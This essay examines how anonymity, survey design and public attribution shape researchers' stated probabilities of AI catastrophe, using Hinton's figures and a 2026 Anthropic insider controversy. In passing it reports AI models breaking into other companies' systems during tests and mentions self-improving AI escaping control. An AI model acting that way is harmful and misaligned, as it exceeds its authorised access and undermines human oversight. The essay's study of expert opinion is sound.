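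*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the machine learning researchers who replied to a 2019 survey with those who did not. Respondents had lower scores on a common measure of research output and citations, and were more likely to work in universities.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that asks experts for forecasts about AI every month. Of respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Many people in that movement worry about existential risk from AI, so this difference probably matters more for questions about catastrophe. Staff of leading AI labs were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees.

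Correcting for these differences hardly changed the panel's results. But the panel's early questions were about topics such as electricity use and scores on a mathematics benchmark, and answers about catastrophe probably depend much more on ties to effective altruism. Reweighting also can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how worried people already were when they were invited.

People who publish estimates under their own names are also a self-selected group, and Bensinger suspected that optimists had been more likely to do so. He added that with so few public estimates, chance could have a lasting effect. If the first person to publish happened to be an optimist, that might encourage other optimists to publish and discourage pessimists. Signed estimates would then be lower than anonymous ones even if everyone reported what they believed.

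### What the questions meant to respondents

If respondents took the questions literally, the 2020 survey should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's. It asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, while Bensinger asked about narrower causes. The 2020 survey defined an existential catastrophe as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, but its organisers thought some respondents might have had only extinction in mind. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less" sounds milder, and readers of his results disagreed about how much of the future's value would have to be lost.

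The comments on Bensinger's survey show how much the answers depended on how people read the questions. One person who answered 50% to the question about AI behaviour wrote that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the question literally. Their anonymity was the same under either reading, so an attribution effect would have to be very large to stand out against differences like these. The time limit also affected estimates, with the median falling from 10% to 5% when the 2020 survey asked only about the next 50 years.

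The answer choices in the 2020 survey may also have lowered the results. They started at 0.0001% and included fourteen below 10% but only two above 90%, which could have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal.

### The organiser as an audience

Bensinger removed respondents' names from the spreadsheet he published, so at least some respondents were evidently anonymous to the public but not to him. Many of them knew that he thought a catastrophe was likely. Some may also have followed the online argument that led to the survey. In it, he had quoted a prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to his question about safety research. He acknowledged that all this could have influenced the answers.

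Of the 19 people he used to check the prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. This is evidence against a strong effect from respondents wanting to please him, but a small effect could still have raised many of the answers by a few points.

Both surveys offered some form of anonymity, and differences in who was asked, the wording and the list of answers could plausibly explain the gap between their results. Attribution could still have an effect, but a modest one wouldn't be detectable in a comparison with this many other differences.

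### What later surveys promised

To judge how candid anonymous answers are, we need to know what organisers told respondents beforehand. This is unclear for several prominent surveys.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The survey's questions are public, and an ethics committee at the University of Bonn approved the survey, but that approval doesn't establish which kind of anonymity respondents had.

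The anonymity terms of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and specialists forecast threats to humanity, are also unclear. The tournament is often cited for a group figure, such as a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. A group figure doesn't show the public who gave which forecast, but other participants may have known.

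Murphy and colleagues pay experts about $167 for each survey they complete and give prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations, so the organisers have to know who gave which answer. Where they describe recruitment and payment, they do not mention what they told panellists about attribution. The prizes give panellists a reason to be accurate on questions that will resolve, but no survey can offer that incentive for questions about human extinction.

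Anthropic's terms for the staff survey it published in October 2026 are also unclear. They matter more than usual because Anthropic both organised the survey and employed the respondents. Keeping names from the public would not reassure an employee worried about what a manager would think.

The terms of anonymity are clearer for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write that they collected all answers anonymously, removed identifying details and reported only combined results. Panellists saw unsigned comments and charts of one another's ratings. The organisers could presumably link answers to people, as is usual in a Delphi study.

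The report nevertheless names more than 180 co-authors outside the core team, many of whom were panellists. It also thanks about 50 other panellists by name, along with some who chose to remain anonymous. Like Cooke's experts, most panellists therefore seem to have had their names published but not linked to their answers. Unlike Cooke's experts, they could choose not to be named.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. These figures cover only the 59 people who agreed to have their answers shared, and those who refused may have held different views. A few refusals would not matter much, because a quarter of the 59 gave at least about 50%, and it would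 take about 30 missing answers of 50% or more to raise the median to 50%. The choice of guests is a bigger concern. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

Other surveys of AI researchers have used stronger or more flexible protections for anonymity. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) collected opinions in one online form and names in another, and told respondents so. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) let people who study language technology choose whether to identify themselves to the organisers, who promised not to release their names without permission. For *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a conference's organisers emailed participants an anonymous link.

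| Survey | Known terms | Who could link answers to people |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | Names removed before publication, naming an employer optional | Bensinger, at least for some |
| Language researchers, 2022 | Respondents could identify themselves if they wished | The organisers, for those who did |
| AGI safety practices, 2023 | Names and opinions in separate forms | Nobody, if the forms stayed separate |
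| AI researchers (2,778), 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Unclear | Unclear |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Unclear | The organisers |
| Field, 2025 | No collection of personal information | Nobody, unless an answer gave someone away |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Results include only people who agreed to share answers | Unclear |
| Delphi study, 2026 | Unsigned answers, combined results, optional listing of names | Probably the organisers |
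| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Stronger anonymity makes results harder to check. The consent form for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) promised AI researchers anonymity, so the research team removed professional and demographic details from the data they planned to share. Others therefore won't be able to reproduce the analysis of how opinions varied with those details. For catastrophe estimates, such details include employer and field of work, which explain much of the difference between surveys.

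### Influence without accountability

Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously limited how much panellists' personal interests could affect the results. Anonymity does help with one kind of interest, since someone at an AI company can give a high estimate without annoying her employer. But panellists can still want the panel to reach a particular conclusion, and nobody can ask them to defend an exaggerated answer when it is anonymous.

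The Delphi panel reported average probabilities, which are more sensitive to extreme answers than medians are. Panellists rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If one of 34 experts believed 10% but answered 100%, the average would rise by 2.6 percentage points, and if five did so, by 13 points. The panel's main finding was that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A few exaggerated or dismissive answers could determine whether a risk reached that 10% threshold.

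There is no evidence that anyone did this. Panellists also wrote explanations that others could read, which may have discouraged wild answers.

### Randomising the names

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to give a probability of catastrophe either anonymously or under their own names. Field instead randomly gave each respondent one of four short articles about AI and found no clear effect on their opinions. Only 87 people continued past the article, about 22 per article, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

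In a trial of attribution, experimenters would ask everyone the same question and tell a randomly chosen half that their names would appear beside their answers. The best measure is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the stated probability. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. A comparison of plain percentages would depend mostly on people with high estimates and could miss large relative changes among everyone else.

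To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% two-sided test, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. That is about 63 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 392 for a shift of 0.2.

The February 2026 survey can be used to translate these shifts roughly into percentages. The middle half of its answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log-odds if the log-odds follow a bell curve. A shift of half a standard deviation would then lower a typical answer from 25% to about 15%, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would lower it to about 20%. The smaller shift would still be worth knowing about, but detecting it would take nearly 800 people.

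The next table shows the differences between named and anonymous answers that organisers could have detected in some existing groups if they had split each group evenly between the two. The calculations use the February 2026 respondents' spread of opinion for every group, which is probably too small for groups with more varied views.

| Group | Respondents | Smallest reliably detectable shift | Equivalent fall from 25% |
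|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | 0.84 standard deviations | To 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | 0.73 | To 11% |
| Delphi study, 2026 | 272 | 0.34 | To 17% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 339 | 0.30 | To 18% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 | 0.11 | To 22% |

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. At that rate, a new survey would need about 7,800 invitations to detect a shift of 0.2, so it would be much easier to add the experiment to a large survey that is already planned.

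Refusals are the biggest threat to such a trial. Suppose half the researchers put the probability at 5% and half at 40%, and everyone reports honestly. If half of those with high estimates drop out on learning they will be named, the named group will average 17%, compared with 22.5% in the anonymous group. The trial would appear to show that people lower their estimates in public, although nobody did. Organisers should ask everyone to accept either condition before assigning them to one. The result would then apply only to people willing to be named, so organisers should also report how many refused.

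The anonymous group needs protection that its members can trust, such as separate forms for names and answers, and the organisers should ask them whether they trusted it. The organisers also have to publish the other group's names, because saying they will and then not doing so would be deceptive and would make researchers less likely to believe the next survey. They should wait until everyone has answered, because named answers published early could influence later ones.

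Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and seven people in the persuasion tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at zero. Replacing zero with 0.1% gives a log-odds of −6.9, while 0.0001% gives −13.8. A few such answers could decide the result, so the organisers should choose the replacement values in advance or compare ranks instead of log-odds.

Asking people for an anonymous estimate before the trial would make the trial's results more precise. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, a trial looking for a shift of 0.2 would need about 141 people in each group instead of 392. But people tend to stick to an answer they have already given, so asking for the same estimate earlier could hide the effect. Asking beforehand about a related subject, such as when AI will reach some level of ability, would be safer.

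A few extra questions would help explain any difference between named and anonymous answers. Organisers could ask each person what she thinks her colleagues would say, then check whether named answers were closer to that figure than anonymous ones. They could also include forecasts that resolve within a year, to help distinguish the effect of harder thinking from that of caution about reputation.

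A panel that repeats its questions could use the same trial to study how people revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question nine months apart. The question was how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040. About a quarter of participants changed their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale, so such a panel would have many revisions to compare.

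## AI researchers who put their names to a probability of catastrophe

There is no randomised trial, so the most direct evidence on named estimates of catastrophe comes from researchers who have talked openly about their own. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, gave two figures in 2024 and explained why he usually mentioned only the lower one. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). In September 2026 he publicly gave a figure that shocked many people outside the field.

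### Hinton's two figures

About 38 minutes into a 2024 video, Hinton says he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50%. He adds, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less", and gives 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that accounts for the opinions of everybody he knows.

The lower figure has spread more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published during the controversy of September 2026, lists Hinton at 10 to 20% alongside estimates from Elon Musk and others, and does not mention his higher figure. A reader would naturally take the 10 to 20% for another independent opinion, although Hinton had described it as a blend of other people's opinions.

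Hinton was vaguer in the earlier interview transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Asked whether he shared the concern that human-level AI could be massively dangerous, he answered, "I do a bit." He also said that he had recently shortened his estimate of when such AI would arrive, from 20–50 years to 20 or less. His later percentages may therefore reflect a change of mind as much as greater candour.

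### Personal and all-things-considered views

Hinton's two figures fit a distinction that forecasters often draw between a personal view and an all-things-considered view. A personal view is the probability someone reaches from their own evidence and reasoning, ignoring other people's disagreement. An all-things-considered view also treats other people's opinions as evidence. Someone can hold both at once and honestly report either, as long as listeners know which one it is.

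Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to a 55% chance of catastrophe, and nine colleagues she respects each say 10%. The table shows how her all-things-considered view depends on the weight she gives her own estimate and on whether she averages the probabilities or their log-odds.

| Weight on her own view | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 14.5% | 12% |
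| One quarter | 21% | 17% |
| One half | 32.5% | 27% |

If a researcher counts her own view as one among ten, she ends up between 10 and 20%, as Hinton did. If she gives it as much weight as the other nine combined, she ends up above 20%. With these numbers, she reaches 20% or less only if her own view gets no more than about a fifth of the weight on the first method, or a third on the second.

Deferring to colleagues can distort the result when someone else then averages the answers. Suppose nine researchers personally put the probability at 10% and a tenth puts it at 55%, so the average of their personal views is 14.5%. If the tenth defers by telling a survey 14.5% while her colleagues still say 10%, the survey's average is only 10.45%, because she has already reduced the weight of her own view and the averaging reduces it again. Organisers could avoid this by asking respondents for both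 their personal estimate and the one they reach after taking their colleagues' views into account.

### Deference or conformity

Hinton may have been deferring to informed peers. He has told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and someone who thinks that of his own estimate has good reason to give weight to other people's. If he was deferring, 10 to 20% was his honest view after taking their estimates into account.

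He said that he "actually" thought the risk was above 50% but didn't say so because others disagreed, which also sounds as if he was keeping his belief to himself to conform. Or he may have been acting as a spokesman, and thought that an audience asking a famous scientist about AI deserved a fair summary of what researchers in the field think.

Hinton had left Google the year before and could speak about AI "without considering how it might impact the company", as Fortune (2023) put it. That rules out pressure from an employer, at least in its simplest form. In an interview on the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, he talks about being used to being the only one in the room who was right, after years in which others called his field ridiculous. That history counts against both readings, since he seems unlikely either to hide a number out of embarrassment or to give his own judgment only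 a small share of the weight.

Hinton's remark alone doesn't show whether he was deferring to his more optimistic colleagues' knowledge or avoiding their disapproval, because either motive would produce the same 10 to 20%. Asking him what he would say if he learned that those colleagues had barely thought about the subject might have helped. If he was deferring to their knowledge, he should move back towards 50%, but if he was avoiding their disapproval, he would have no reason to. An anonymous survey that asked for his all-things-considered view would also help, since he would still say 10 to 20% if he was deferring.

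### A figure from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reproduce his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

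Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he stressed that current models posed little risk. He was worried instead about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors.

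Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, then posted his own thread, which he marked as written in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he and Coxon are both right, the people who know most about unreleased models also understate their fears the most in public. But neither gave data, and both had worked at the same company.

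Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also vague. It could mean 11% or 60%, and shows only which side of a threshold his estimate falls on, rather like the "above" and "below" messages in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputation. He may have thought the subject allowed no more precision than that.

Hubinger's figure alarmed some audiences more than others. Inside Anthropic it was unremarkable, because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes other than extinction. Outside the company, it caused an uproar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that within a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. In stating the figure,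 Hubinger could have been conforming to his colleagues while defying public opinion.

### A blunder or a sales pitch

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warning, but a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a dreadful communications mistake or calculated fear marketing.

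Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because they imply that a product dangerous enough to end humanity must be powerful enough to deserve investment. TechCrunch's editors made a milder version of this argument in a discussion summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). One of them, Kirsten Korosec, thought that many researchers were sincerely worried, but that their warnings also suited the companies by showing off what the technology could do.

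Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the theory that warnings about AI catastrophe are marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried as employees. This compares different people, and independent campaigners have incentives of their own. His evidence about Amodei is better because it concerns the same man before and after he had anything to sell. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. That makes it hard to believe that he invented the worry to raise money, though it can't show whether running a company has since raised or lowered his estimate.

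Hubinger's warning doesn't read much like an advertisement, since he admits that Anthropic has no plan for its product's worst failure. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate the share sale. But the sale seems to have gone ahead, since a late-November headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* describes Anthropic going public amid accusations of recklessness. Even if the warning helped the company, that would be little evidence of why Hubinger gave it.

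Coxon's sincerity is easier to judge because he gave up money to make his statement. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he believed what he said, but no evidence that he was right.

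### Whether colleagues then spoke more freely

Several people spoke up after Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, found it striking that senior staff who were keeping their jobs had endorsed a departing critic's claims, because earlier warnings had mostly come from people who were leaving. By October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

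People at AI companies were voicing concern publicly before Coxon posted, so one signed estimate may not have made the next one easier. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly whether things were moving too fast hours before Coxon's post. AI models had also recently broken into other companies' systems during tests, which could have made many people more worried and more willing to talk at the same time.

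The new openness also produced few numbers, with Hubinger's lower bound the exception. Marks said that extinction "could happen in the next few years", and Coxon told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance" of it, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

Researchers also had reasons to keep quiet. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that people from several factions had attacked Coxon personally, picking over details of his account and his life. Anyone at a lab who was thinking of publishing a number could see that they might be treated the same way. Anthropic's reported response was milder. A spokesperson defended its safeguards and said it had always been open about the risks, but neither endorsed nor disowned Hubinger's figure. Nobody has counted the employees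 who decided to say nothing, so we can't tell whether researchers became freer to speak overall.

### Which way the pressures push

The Hubinger episode and the arguments around it suggest a fairly long list of pressures on a named estimate.

| Pressure | Likely effect on the stated probability |
|---|---|
| An employer that wants to reassure customers and regulators | Lowers it |
| An employer that gains if danger looks like power, or if strict rules keep out rivals | Raises it |
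| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Keep some people silent and hide the reasons of others |
| Fear of seeming alarmist | Lowers it |
| Loyalty to the AI safety movement | Raises it |
| Loyalty to open models or fast progress | Lowers it |
| Public attention | Raises it for people who want to be heard, and lowers it for people who fear a backlash |
| Working among worried colleagues | Raises it, perhaps by changing what the person believes |

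The direction of an employer's influence on a researcher's stated probability is the least certain. Hubinger's critics disagreed about whether he had helped or harmed Anthropic, and he may not have known himself. If nobody knows which probability would help the company, an employee can't easily adjust an estimate in its favor.

Legal terms probably affect which researchers speak publicly more than they affect the estimates those researchers give. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Someone who left thinking the risk was 5% would have had much less reason to turn down the money. Former employees who are free to criticise will therefore tend to be the most worried, even if each reports exactly what he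 believes. Confidentiality may also prevent current staff from describing the evidence for their estimates when it comes from unreleased models.

The last row of the table gives Lambert's main complaint. He says people at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He doesn't accuse them of exaggerating on purpose. If he is right, promising these researchers anonymity would not change the probabilities they state, because they believe the distorted ones. His evidence comes from his own conversations and those of friends at other organisations. Lab employees could answer that they are worried because they have seen more.

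### Researchers who give very low figures

Lambert, also forecasting under his own name, puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", though he takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, by contrast, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%.

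Researchers who give low estimates have interests at stake, just as those who give high ones do. LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Lambert supports openly released models and says he feels "particularly exposed", because he expects severe restrictions on them if someone uses one in a deliberate attack. He also thinks the controversy has left very little room for people who believe in AI risks but not in extinction, so moderates may now face social penalties too. None of this shows that LeCun or Lambert is slanting his answer, and Hubinger's salary doesn't show that he is either.

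Neither LeCun nor Lambert gave a percentage, which can make a pooled estimate very uncertain. "Too low to discuss" could mean 1% or 0.0001%. Averaging each with a forecast of 10% gives 5.5% and 5.0%, but averaging the log-odds instead gives 3.2% and 0.03%, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Economists and intelligence analysts can expect their forecasts to be checked against what happens. Hubinger's forecast runs until 2036, but the public judged it within hours, so its effect on his reputation had little to do with its accuracy. When the decade ends, there will be only one outcome to score the forecast against, and nobody will be left to score it if the catastrophe has happened.

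| Stated chance of extinction | Brier score if humanity survives | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the middle column can ever affect anyone's career. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the part of her expected score that she could live to see is

(1 − p)r².

A forecaster normally gets her best expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. But a forecast of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, and the penalty is then the square of the probability she stated, which is smallest at zero. A forecaster who cared only about her record would therefore always say 0%, whatever she believed. Those who give high estimates must have some other motive, which might be honesty, a wish to prevent the disaster, or attention in the meantime.

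Survival would be only weak evidence about who had been right. Suppose a reader in 2026 thinks it equally likely that the true risk of extinction over ten years is 10% or 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the reader's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 48%. If the choice were instead between 50% and 1%, confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 34%. Calibration is normally measured over many comparable events, but human extinction can happen only once. A pessimist could also argue, perhaps correctly, that her warning had led people to take precautions.

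People can bet on a catastrophe that would leave no survivors if the optimist pays first. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. Ignoring interest, a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% would expect to break even by repaying $111, and a person who puts it at 1% by repaying $101. Those repayments are equivalent to interest of about 1.1% and 0.1% a year, so ordinary doubts about interest rates, or about whether the other person will pay, would easily outweigh the difference between their beliefs.

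Some of these problems shrink for lesser catastrophes. If a researcher forecasts that AI will cause a million deaths within five years, people will still be around to check. Researchers can also build a record by forecasting the steps that are supposed to lead to extinction, such as how quickly AI takes over AI research. The weak point is inferring from such a record that their forecasts of extinction are reliable too. Lambert grants that many insiders have repeatedly been right about what AI would be able to do, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

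Until 2036, critics can judge these estimates only by their reasoning. They can ask Hubinger why he expects self-improving AI to escape control, or Lambert why he expects human bottlenecks to slow it down. Judging the reasoning is a poor substitute for scoring the estimates, because good explanations were only a weak sign of accuracy even in the forecasting tournament.
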